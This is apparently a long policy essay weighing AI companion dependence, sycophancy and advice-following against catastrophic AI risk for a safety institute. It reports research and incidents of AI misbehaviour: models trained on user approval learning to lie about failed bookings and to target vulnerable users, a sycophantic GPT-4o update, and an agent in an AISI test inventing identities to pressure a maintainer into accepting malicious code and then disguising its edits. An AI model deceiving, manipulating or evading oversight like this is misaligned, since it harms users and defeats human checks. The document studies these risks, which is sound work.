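At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Over the month, however, users of the warm versions grew more attached. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Psychologists call this a gap between "liking" and "wanting", which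 also occurs in gambling and drug addiction.

Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects on attachment, while the warmest put some people off. The typical commercial model of 2025 was close to the moderate level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Even so, the warm versions did not change people's wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another.) This rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also close to zero.

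The subject of conversation mattered slightly more. People who spent the month discussing their feelings had marginally worse emotional health at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. The gap may reflect a missed benefit more than a harm. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group did better and the feelings group did about the same, though people were not randomly assigned to the two trials.

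Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they call signals of dependency formation. Ratings vary from week to week, and that variation alone would put some people in this group, so the difference between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed personal matters, as companions usually do, there was one more for every 11 people.

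This is the best evidence so far that a model's design can increase one component of dependence. It doesn't show emotional dependence itself, which would also require that people struggled to stop and that their lives suffered. Participants in the trial didn't have to give up anything they valued to keep their ten minutes a day.

The result also bears on whether dependence belongs among frontier risks. The model in the trial was far smaller than the leading commercial systems, yet warmth alone made people more attached. This supports the view that dependence comes more from design than from advanced capability, although the trial did not compare a weaker model with a stronger one.

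According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, an audit of six major companion apps found that five used emotionally manipulative tactics when users said goodbye. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, and others described physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement among ordinary people. This result shows that the tactics affect how long people stay, but it doesn't show how they feel a month later.

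### Flattery and other people

Florence Enock's Oxford trial is testing whether a patient, agreeable chatbot makes real people seem like worse company. Ibrahim and colleagues, one of whom works at the British institute, have already found some evidence that it can. They assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to have no such conversations.

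Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real social lives than participants who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Their lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt clearly better understood by those people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic one the gap nearly disappeared.

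Another explanation is that the chatbot had turned them against whoever they were complaining about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes the explanation less likely, but three weeks of agreement might still have that effect.

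A difference of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, meaning the researchers planned to examine it but not as a test of their main hypothesis. Sycophancy had no significant effect on participants' intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. These comparisons are with a neutral chatbot, so they show the effect of sycophancy, not the effect of using AI at all.

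Users may not welcome less sycophantic chatbots. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Advice that people follow without benefiting

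*People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports the British institute's advice trial, in which 2,302 British adults each had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth chatted about hobbies. The model's instructions varied among the eight groups.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate was also high in the hobby group, where 59.5% said they had followed the suggestions they received. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% reported following even consequential advice. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

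Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 standard deviations. The difference had gone by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same pattern appeared in the hobby group, so people who act on suggestions were probably going to feel better anyway. Without the hobby group, the researchers might have concluded that the advice helped.

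The results of the clinical questionnaires show even more clearly why trials need comparison groups. In each group, about 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on measures of depression or anxiety, or crossed the threshold for possible illness. The rate was much the same whether they had talked to ChatGPT about their marriage or about fishing. Without that comparison, a headline could have reported only that one person in 14 deteriorated after talking to ChatGPT.

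However, the trial could not have revealed the effects of dangerous advice, because the researchers used a filter to block harmful messages before anyone saw them. In a later check, only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The trial therefore shows that generally sensible advice does people little good or harm on average. Since people follow most of what they are told, a model that gave worse advice could do real damage. An institute can test the quality of a model's advice without a month-long trial.

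### Two weeks without AI

Most trials compare one chatbot with another. In the most informative recent exception, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants. They randomly assigned each person to go without for either one day or two weeks.

Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their general mood and wellbeing did not change significantly, and they worked about as long as before.

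Surprisingly, about 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Some said that without it they had started asking friends, relatives and colleagues the questions they would normally have typed. If this is the mechanism, a chatbot can make someone lonelier just by answering practical questions well, such as how to fix a dishwasher, and testing it for clingy behavior would not detect the problem.

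The effect did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day, which counts against the idea that more use means more harm. It was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Perhaps AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, but early adopters may also differ from others in ways nobody measured.

These results call for caution, partly because participants knew whether they were abstaining. Someone who has given up ChatGPT for a fortnight may expect to feel more sociable and report accordingly. Asking the comparison group to abstain for a day reduces this problem but can't remove it. Two weeks after the trial, the group that had abstained for a fortnight reported using AI much less than the comparison group, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in number of messages or time spent.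 If participants misjudged their AI use, they may also have misjudged their loneliness.

The reduction in loneliness was somewhat larger at that point. But only 442 people answered the final survey, including 76% of the abstainers and 66% of the comparison group. Because more of the comparison group dropped out, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

The trial also presumably left out the people most dependent on AI, because participants had to be willing to give it up for two weeks in return for $40 a week.

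### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots often make people feel better for a while. In Kirk's trial, the warm versions lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this advantage faded over the month. In the advice trial, talking about hobbies gave people a boost that was gone by the follow-up. Even a brief lift has some value to a person having a bad night.

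Products designed for mental health may have longer-lasting benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial, among American students, of Flourish, an app whose chatbot holds short conversations and then suggests exercises based on wellbeing research. A companion that earns more the longer its user stays is a very different product, so a good result for an app like Flourish would be weak evidence that ChatGPT or Replika helps people.

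The international scientific reviews reflect this uncertainty. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the risks of AI companions as underexplored and likely to vary with the user, the purpose and the software's design. It cited possible therapeutic uses for loneliness and depression, but also emotional dependence, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found the evidence mixed. Its sources included a study entitled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* and an account of mental-health harms among Replika users who had become dependent.

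"Mixed" results can mean that some of the studies are wrong, or that the effects differ from person to person. An AI companion may help a housebound man with no visitors but lead a student to lose her friends. The average effect would then be close to zero even though both people had changed a good deal. The trials by Ibrahim and Zhao came out after the review and add some evidence of harm to people's social lives, but the effects in both were small and limited to a few outcomes.

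### Harms too rare for a trial

Small average effects are compatible with a few very serious cases, which trials of the present size would almost certainly miss. Suppose a chatbot triggered psychosis in 0.07% of its users, the rate OpenAI gives for possible signs of it. The researchers would then expect one or two cases among the 2,028 people in Kirk's trial. If they saw none, they could confidently rule out only rates above about 0.15%. At that rate, more than a million people out of 800 million would still be affected.

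They would also need to separate cases the chatbot caused from those that would have occurred anyway. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups. That is nearly as many as had taken part in all the British institute's persuasion research by 2025.

Researchers also cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage them, and responsible researchers step in when participants show distress. Trials therefore tend to study healthy adults who use chatbots moderately under supervision, while the lawsuits concern people who used them for hours, alone and often at night. Even if Adam Raine's parents are entirely right about ChatGPT's role in his death, these trials could have produced the same results.

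For rare harms, clinicians' case reports can show that a harm is possible, and researchers can use simulated patients to test how a model responds. The most useful evidence would probably come from the companies. When a developer updates a model, it could give the new version to a random half of its users for the first few weeks and compare how often signs of crisis appear in each half. With hundreds of millions of users, the company would detect differences that no university could, and it would expose nobody to a model it wasn't already offering. If a company agreed, the British institute could help design the comparison and check the results.

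## Whether many small harms can matter as much as a rare catastrophe

A fault that badly affects only a tiny share of a popular chatbot's users can still harm a million people. Many supporters of a broad remit rely on this kind of arithmetic. Their argument from scale has three premises:

1. Public effort should go where it prevents the most harm.
2. Everyday psychological harms are large in total, because so many people use AI.
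3. An institute can reduce them.

If all three are true, an institute shouldn't dismiss emotional dependence just because a single case is trivial compared with a pandemic. Whether it should prioritize dependence over pandemics depends on how much harm it would prevent by working on each.

### The two sums

For everyday harm, the amount an institute prevents is:

people exposed × share harmed × share of that harm caused by AI × severity × fraction the institute could prevent

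For a catastrophe, it is:

probability × size × reduction in probability

The "share caused by AI" excludes users who would have become ill or lonely anyway. The "reduction in probability" is the proportion of the risk that the institute's work removes, so cutting a risk from 1% to 0.9% is a reduction of one tenth.

A comparison of the two problems must estimate how much the same effort, such as ten staff for ten years, would reduce each one. People often compare the total size of the problems instead, but a problem the ten staff can't affect, however large, should count for nothing in deciding where to put them.

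### A worked example

Suppose a minister can pay for ten more staff for a decade and must assign them all to one subject. Every number here is an assumption, rounded to keep the arithmetic easy. The unit of harm is one lost year of healthy life. Someone who dies 40 years early loses 40 years, and someone who spends a year at half their usual health loses half a year.

Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 1% of them, or 10 million, suffer serious psychological harm during the decade. If AI causes a fifth of that harm, it accounts for the equivalent of 2 million cases. If each case means the loss of half a healthy year, the total loss is a million years. By preventing 1% of that loss, the ten staff would save 10,000 healthy years.

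On the other side, there is a 1% chance that someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. They would lose 40 healthy years each, or 4 billion in total, so the expected loss is 40 million years. The ten staff remove a thousandth of the risk and so save an expected 40,000 healthy years, four times as many as they would by working on everyday harm.

The table shows which work saves more if two of the assumptions change.

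| | Staff remove 1/10,000 of the catastrophic risk (4,000 years) | Staff remove 1/1,000 (40,000 years) | Staff remove 1/100 (400,000 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes 5% of the everyday harm (2,500 years) | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| AI causes 20% (10,000 years) | Everyday harm | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| AI causes 90% (45,000 years) | Everyday harm | Everyday harm, narrowly | Catastrophe |

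If AI causes 20% of the everyday harm, work on that harm ranks above work on catastrophic risk when the staff would remove less than one part in 4,000 of the catastrophic risk. If they would remove one part in 1,000, work on everyday harm ranks higher when AI causes more than 80% of that harm.

The result depends more on how much ten staff reduce the risk of a pandemic than on AI's share of the harm. AI can't cause more than all of the harm, so raising its share from 20% can multiply the total by five at most. But sensible people could disagree by a factor of 100 or more about how much the staff reduce pandemic risk. A better trial of chatbots would narrow the disagreement about AI's share, but not the one about pandemic risk.

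### Weak points in the premises

The principle that effort should go where it prevents the most harm is widely accepted in public health, but it supports a mixture of work more often than a single priority. The British institute already has many staff testing for catastrophic risks. The next psychologist it hires will probably find easier and more useful work than another specialist joining a team that has already done the obvious tests. A few posts in psychology could therefore be a good use of money even if catastrophe work prevents more harm per staff member on average. This reasoning favours a small programme on dependence, but gives little support for making dependence a priority in every model test.

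The claim that everyday harms are large in total is weaker than it appears. Kirk's month-long trial found no average effect of warm chatbots on emotional health. An effect too small to detect could still be large when multiplied by a billion people, but the trial's results are consistent with either a slight harm or a slight benefit, so the total could be either. The argument from scale is stronger when based on serious cases such as psychosis, suicide and dependence that badly disrupts people's lives. These harms are clearly severe, but the share caused by AI is unknown because the trials were far too small to measure it.

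Critics also say that the benefits of chatbots must be subtracted from the harms. All the benefits matter when judging whether the world would be better without chatbots, but an institute choosing what to work on should subtract only those that its remedy would remove. Hardly anyone loses anything when a developer stops its model from agreeing with users who think their neighbours are spies. But making a companion chatbot colder so that fewer people become attached to it may deprive a housebound man of the conversation he most looks forward to, and the institute should count that loss.

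It is also uncertain how much harm an institute can prevent. The improvement OpenAI reported in its model's replies to distressed users suggests that developers can fix some of these problems quickly. But OpenAI made that improvement itself, and an institute can take credit only for improvements that a company would have made later or not at all. If an institute's tests lead a company to fix a problem six months sooner, the institute has prevented six months of harm. Its effect on catastrophes should be counted the same way, since developers also employ people to prevent those.

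### Estimates of catastrophic risk in late 2026

Some experts' estimates are much higher than the 1% in the example. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The article also cites estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

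If humanity went extinct, about 8 billion people would lose 40 healthy years each, or 320 billion in total. At Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance, the expected loss is 32 billion years. The ten staff would then save more than the 10,000 years from work on everyday harms if they reduced the risk of extinction by one three-millionth of its current level. This doesn't count people who would otherwise have been born later. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a company can withdraw a bad chatbot and most of its users can recover.

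Someone could accept all of this and still distrust the conclusion, because nobody can distinguish a team that removes one part in three million of a risk from one that removes none or slightly adds to it. The same reasoning would also favor reducing the risk over nearly everything else a government does, including running hospitals, so it doesn't help much in choosing between projects.

Hubinger offered the figure as a personal view. In the post quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans' within next decade*, he called the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their successors. If he is right, an institute that tests this year's models can reduce the main risk only if its methods still work on much more capable systems or its findings persuade governments to act in time. A high probability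 of catastrophe therefore doesn't mean that an institute can do much to prevent it.

Others suspect exaggeration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger wrote, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (2026) reports the former minister Darren Jones as saying that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype". Coxon denied that it was a stunt. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute disagrees with Coxon and Hubinger more fundamentally. It treats AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, which changes society over decades, and argues that the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent. The essay doesn't put a probability on catastrophe, but it warns that drastic measures to reduce the risk from superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

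Formal assessments are more cautious than Hubinger but don't give a probability to use in the calculation either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates most risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that the report covers three threats: misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend; the automation of AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. The catastrophe team in the example saves 40,000 years if "low" means one in 100, but only 400 if it means one in 10,000.

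METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report in two stages. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and they thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. This is limited reassurance, because the risk should rise as models become more capable.

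In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about automated research, finding that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR had unusually good access for its accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

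### Whether uncertainty favours everyday harms

Defenders of work on everyday harms reply that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe any better than they know how much psychological harm AI causes. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) supports them in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, where she calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to seize control, and that a good score on a company's tests may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on them.

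The reply is a fair criticism of false precision, but if the aim is to prevent the most harm on average, uncertainty favors the catastrophe team. Suppose the three reductions in the table (one part in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100) are equally likely. The catastrophe team then saves 148,000 years on average, nearly four times the middle figure, because the most optimistic case accounts for most of the average. Averaging the three values for AI's share in the same way gives the everyday team about 19,000 years, so the catastrophe team's lead grows from a factor of four to nearly eight. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to argue that the optimistic case is very unlikely, or that catastrophe work may backfire and so its range of estimates should include negative values.

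A better reply is that everyday harms are already happening, so researchers can see whether their attempts to reduce them work. Allan Brooks spent a month deluded, whatever share of such cases AI causes overall. If a developer changes a model to make it less likely to encourage delusions like his, researchers can check within weeks whether the change worked and try again if it didn't. A team that learns from its mistakes might prevent 1% of the harm in its first year and 5% in its fifth. Researchers who work on catastrophes can test whether a safeguard survives an attack, but they can't measure how much it lowers the chance of a pandemic.

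But feedback also weakens the argument. When harm is visible, families sue, journalists report it, and companies have some reason to fix it, so an institute's work is less likely to change the outcome. A catastrophe that gives no warning may get too little attention from everyone until it is too late to learn from it.

### Adding up harms across people

The argument from scale also assumes that small harms to many people can add up to something as bad as a great harm to a few. If a million people each lose one hour of healthy life, they lose about 114 years in total, almost as much as three people who each die 40 years early. Some philosophers think it would be wrong to let the three die to save the million an hour each. They believe that the people with the most to lose have a stronger claim to help, which no number of trivial losses to others can outweigh.

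The objection to adding up small harms is strong when the harms are slightly duller evenings, but weak when they are suicides, psychotic episodes and broken marriages, which nobody considers trivial. Many people who reject adding up wasted hours would still add up harms serious enough to compare with a death. They would tell an institute to ignore mild dissatisfaction, however common, and count only the most serious cases.

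The objection also applies to the case for prioritising catastrophes. In the worked example, the ten staff cut a 1% chance of 100 million deaths by a thousandth. This lowers the average person's risk of dying in the pandemic by about one in eight million, given a world population of 8 billion. Someone who refuses to add up tiny losses must explain why it is acceptable to add up tiny reductions in risk. They could answer that each death, if it happened, would be a large loss to one person. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to a chatbot fault that slightly raises every user's risk of suicide.

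### Small harms that feed one another

The calculations so far weigh everyday harms against catastrophes, but some philosophers deny that the two are separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller disruptions weaken society, until it collapses after a shock that a healthier society might have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much.

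Her illustration is set in 2040. People rely on AI assistants for decisions and companionship, personalised propaganda has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Weakened markets crash, and disinformation turns the public's distrust into unrest. Governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

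Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. The second claim separates this from the argument from scale, because unrelated harms, such as a million people each spending a lonely evening, add up without making one another worse.

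In his account, harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to deal with other harms. A government that spends its time on cyberattacks has less time for other problems, much as Britain's health service had little spare capacity at the peaks of the pandemic. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes have less reason to fix public services. A society weakened in these ways might let a few people or companies gain lasting control, hand most important decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests, or fail to stop an AI takeover it could otherwise have resisted.

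Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate, just as NASA studies how a mission might fail. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and leaves out most of AI's benefits. His model therefore gives a reason to look for interactions between harms, but doesn't provide a probability to use in the calculation.

### What dependence and manipulation would have to do

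Bales doesn't discuss emotional dependence. He mentions deskilling once, as one reason people might fail to notice or correct the mistakes of AI systems that run most of society. Kasirzadeh gives manipulation a large role, but she mostly describes propaganda and assistants that steer whole populations. So anyone who wants to treat everyday psychological harm as an accumulative risk has to supply the missing steps in the argument.

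For dependence on AI to matter as much as a rare catastrophe, it would have to damage something that society needs in a crisis. A man who is miserable because he can't stop talking to an AI companion may still vote, do his job and help his neighbour when the power fails. But a crisis would be harder to handle if millions of people stopped knowing their neighbours, or if they trusted one chatbot over every doctor and newspaper. There is little evidence that dependence has such effects. Zhao's volunteers met slightly more people when they gave up AI, but Ibrahim's sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others.

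The damage would also have to build up faster than people recover from it. Kirk's volunteers grew more attached over the month, which fits this pattern, but many of the other effects in the trials were small or faded within weeks. Kasirzadeh suggests that one successful manipulation makes people more vulnerable to the next. But if people become warier when they discover that a chatbot has misled them, the damage will tend to limit itself. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results by early 2025.

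A further condition, that the harms affect many people at once, may be easier to meet. Ordinary causes of loneliness affect people at different times and in different ways, but most people who use AI for emotional support use general-purpose assistants from a few companies. If one company changed its model, or an attacker gained control of it, millions of people could be influenced in the same way on the same day.

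Attachment could also make it harder for a government to respond to a dangerous model. Suppose a government wants to withdraw a popular model because testers have caught it deceiving its operators. Millions of users who regard it as a friend protest, ministers hesitate, and the model stays in service for another month. This could happen even if nobody manipulated the users on purpose. An everyday harm would then have made a decisive catastrophe more likely, without any general collapse of society. An institute could begin to test this cheaply by asking volunteers at the end of a trial like Kirk's whether they would accept the withdrawal of their chatbot on safety grounds, and comparing the answers of those who had the warm and cold versions.

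In the worked example, the everyday team saves 10,000 healthy years directly. To match the catastrophe team's 40,000, it would have to save another 30,000 by making a catastrophe less likely, which means reducing that risk three-quarters as much as a team that works on nothing else. Research on companion apps seems unlikely to achieve this, though research on how attached officials or whole electorates become to a single system has a better chance. Someone who adopts the accumulative view should therefore care most about the everyday harms that weaken a society's defences, which may not be the ones that hurt individual users most.

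Even on this view, the work doesn't necessarily belong to a safety institute. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

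## Whether everyday harms are a test bed for larger persuasion risks

Someone who thinks catastrophes should come first can still want an institute to study companion apps, as a test bed for how a far more capable system might influence voters, ministers or the engineers who are supposed to switch it off. Researchers can't experiment with such a system, but they can give a thousand volunteers a chatbot for a month. The argument works only if all of the following are true:

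1. Everyday influence and large-scale influence draw on the same abilities in a model.
2. Everyday use has effects that researchers can measure.
3. Their findings, or at least their methods, carry over to the larger case.
4. The results would change how an institute deals with the larger risk.

The British institute has already measured changes in attachment and opinion in tens of thousands of people, so hardly anyone disputes that the effects are measurable. The other premises are harder to establish. Suppose researchers find that people chat for longer with a bot that remembers their dog's name. That finding could be correct and still not help anyone protect an official from a model that persuades by citing thirty statistics.

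In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute asserts a link between small and large influence. It uses a detective game in which players may lie about their gender, and it calls the behaviours in this game "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". Over repeated rounds, the researchers learn how well a chatbot reads another player's intentions, which deceptive strategies it uses and whether some groups of people are easier to fool.

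The agenda doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. A system trying to avoid correction would probably have to deceive people at some point. It would need to guess what a supervisor suspected, invent an explanation and keep the story consistent. A chatbot that can't fool a stranger about its gender is unlikely to manage this, so a poor score is mildly reassuring. A good score is harder to interpret, because the researchers tell the chatbot to lie and the game can't show whether it would do so without being told. The detective also expects lies, whereas the user of a companion chatbot has usually stopped looking for them.

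### Training on approval

Better evidence for a link comes from how developers train models. In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on the approval of simulated users. The settings included therapy-style conversations, help with bookings and advice about risky behaviour.

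The model learned to manipulate users without being told to. It told users that a booking had gone through when the system had failed, because users who believed this gave better ratings. It also encouraged people to do harmful things they already wanted to do. In one widely reported reply, it told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to such replies. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards almost everyone else, so a tester who doesn't resemble the 2% may see nothing wrong. The team tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples. These measures sometimes helped but sometimes taught the model subtler forms of manipulation, and standard tests for sycophancy often missed the problem.

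Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and companies don't train models on user approval alone. But a similar, milder problem soon appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

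OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. Within days, people were posting examples of ChatGPT praising obviously bad ideas, including a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

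The two cases support a common cause. A model trained on people's reactions learns to do whatever produces the reaction its developer chose, and developers can choose reactions other than approval. Researchers at the British institute later trained models to persuade people in much the same way, using a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change the listener's opinion most.

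The common cause also matters for control, because developers rely on people to judge whether a model has done a task well. If a model learns to produce work that only looks right, its supervisors may approve it.

However, a sycophantic model reinforces its user's views, while the larger fear is of a model that changes them. GPT-4o's responses praised people's existing plans as wonderful. A model like that would be poorly suited to turning a minister against her own policy, but it could easily stop her from noticing that the policy was failing. Research on sycophancy is therefore more useful for understanding complacent oversight than mass persuasion.

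An institute can already act on this evidence by asking developers whether they train on user ratings. It can also test new models with simulated users who resemble the vulnerable 2%, as SIM-VAIL does for people with mental illness.

### An agent that tried to deceive a stranger

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real person during one of the British institute's tests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To test the limits of what the models could do, staff had allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

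In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

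Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. Its task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty instruction led it to believe there was no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour is outside a test.

This was a small example of what people who make the test-bed argument fear, a system using social pressure to get past a human check. It shows that the danger is more than theoretical, but it is weak evidence that studying everyday harms would help, because the maintainer had no attachment to the agent's invented characters. The agent made it look as if several people agreed, a trick human fraudsters have long used.

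The institute's remedies were also technical. AISI decided to restrict internet access during such tests, monitor agents as they run and check that each task has a legitimate solution. These measures don't require understanding why people grow fond of chatbots. Psychologists could still measure how often reviewers give in to this kind of pressure, since one maintainer's good judgement is little evidence of how others would respond. They would learn more from studying programmers who review code than users of companion apps.

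### Where companies draw the line

If a company has a threshold for manipulation, a test result can affect whether or how it releases a model. In 2025, two leading companies made opposite decisions about whether to have such a threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the severe dangers the company tests for before a release. From December 2023 it included persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025 and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The sycophantic update came out ten days later. Testing for persuasion probably wouldn't have prevented it, because a test of whether a model can change people's minds doesn't detect whether it agrees with everything they say.

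In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would probably result. Like the EU code's category of harmful manipulation, this threshold excludes most of what happens between a companion app and one lonely user. DeepMind judged that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached the threshold.

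*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests for manipulation. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that argued for one option. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The rest talked to a version that had the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Participants could then back their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. They learned only afterwards that the petitions, funds and supplements were invented.

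In the policy experiments, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. But the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds or acted. The researchers therefore warn against predicting how well manipulative techniques work from how often they appear. Their warning matters for an institute that wants quick results, because counting manipulative phrases in a transcript is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

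Lessons from everyday use could mislead, because a tactic that keeps someone in a conversation may be useless for changing what they believe. Companion apps that make users feel guilty about leaving keep them chatting longer. In DeepMind's experiments, however, people were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. This is only a correlation, and perhaps Gemini appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

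The results didn't transfer well even within the study. Compared with the cards, Gemini was most effective on investments, less so on policy and least effective on health, perhaps partly because the health cards were unusually convincing. Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States. If findings about investment funds are a poor guide to food supplements, even with the same model and much the same procedure, findings about companion apps are probably a worse guide to how AI might persuade senior government officials. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test companionship, romance or mental health, and suggest that others should.

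### What makes a chatbot persuasive

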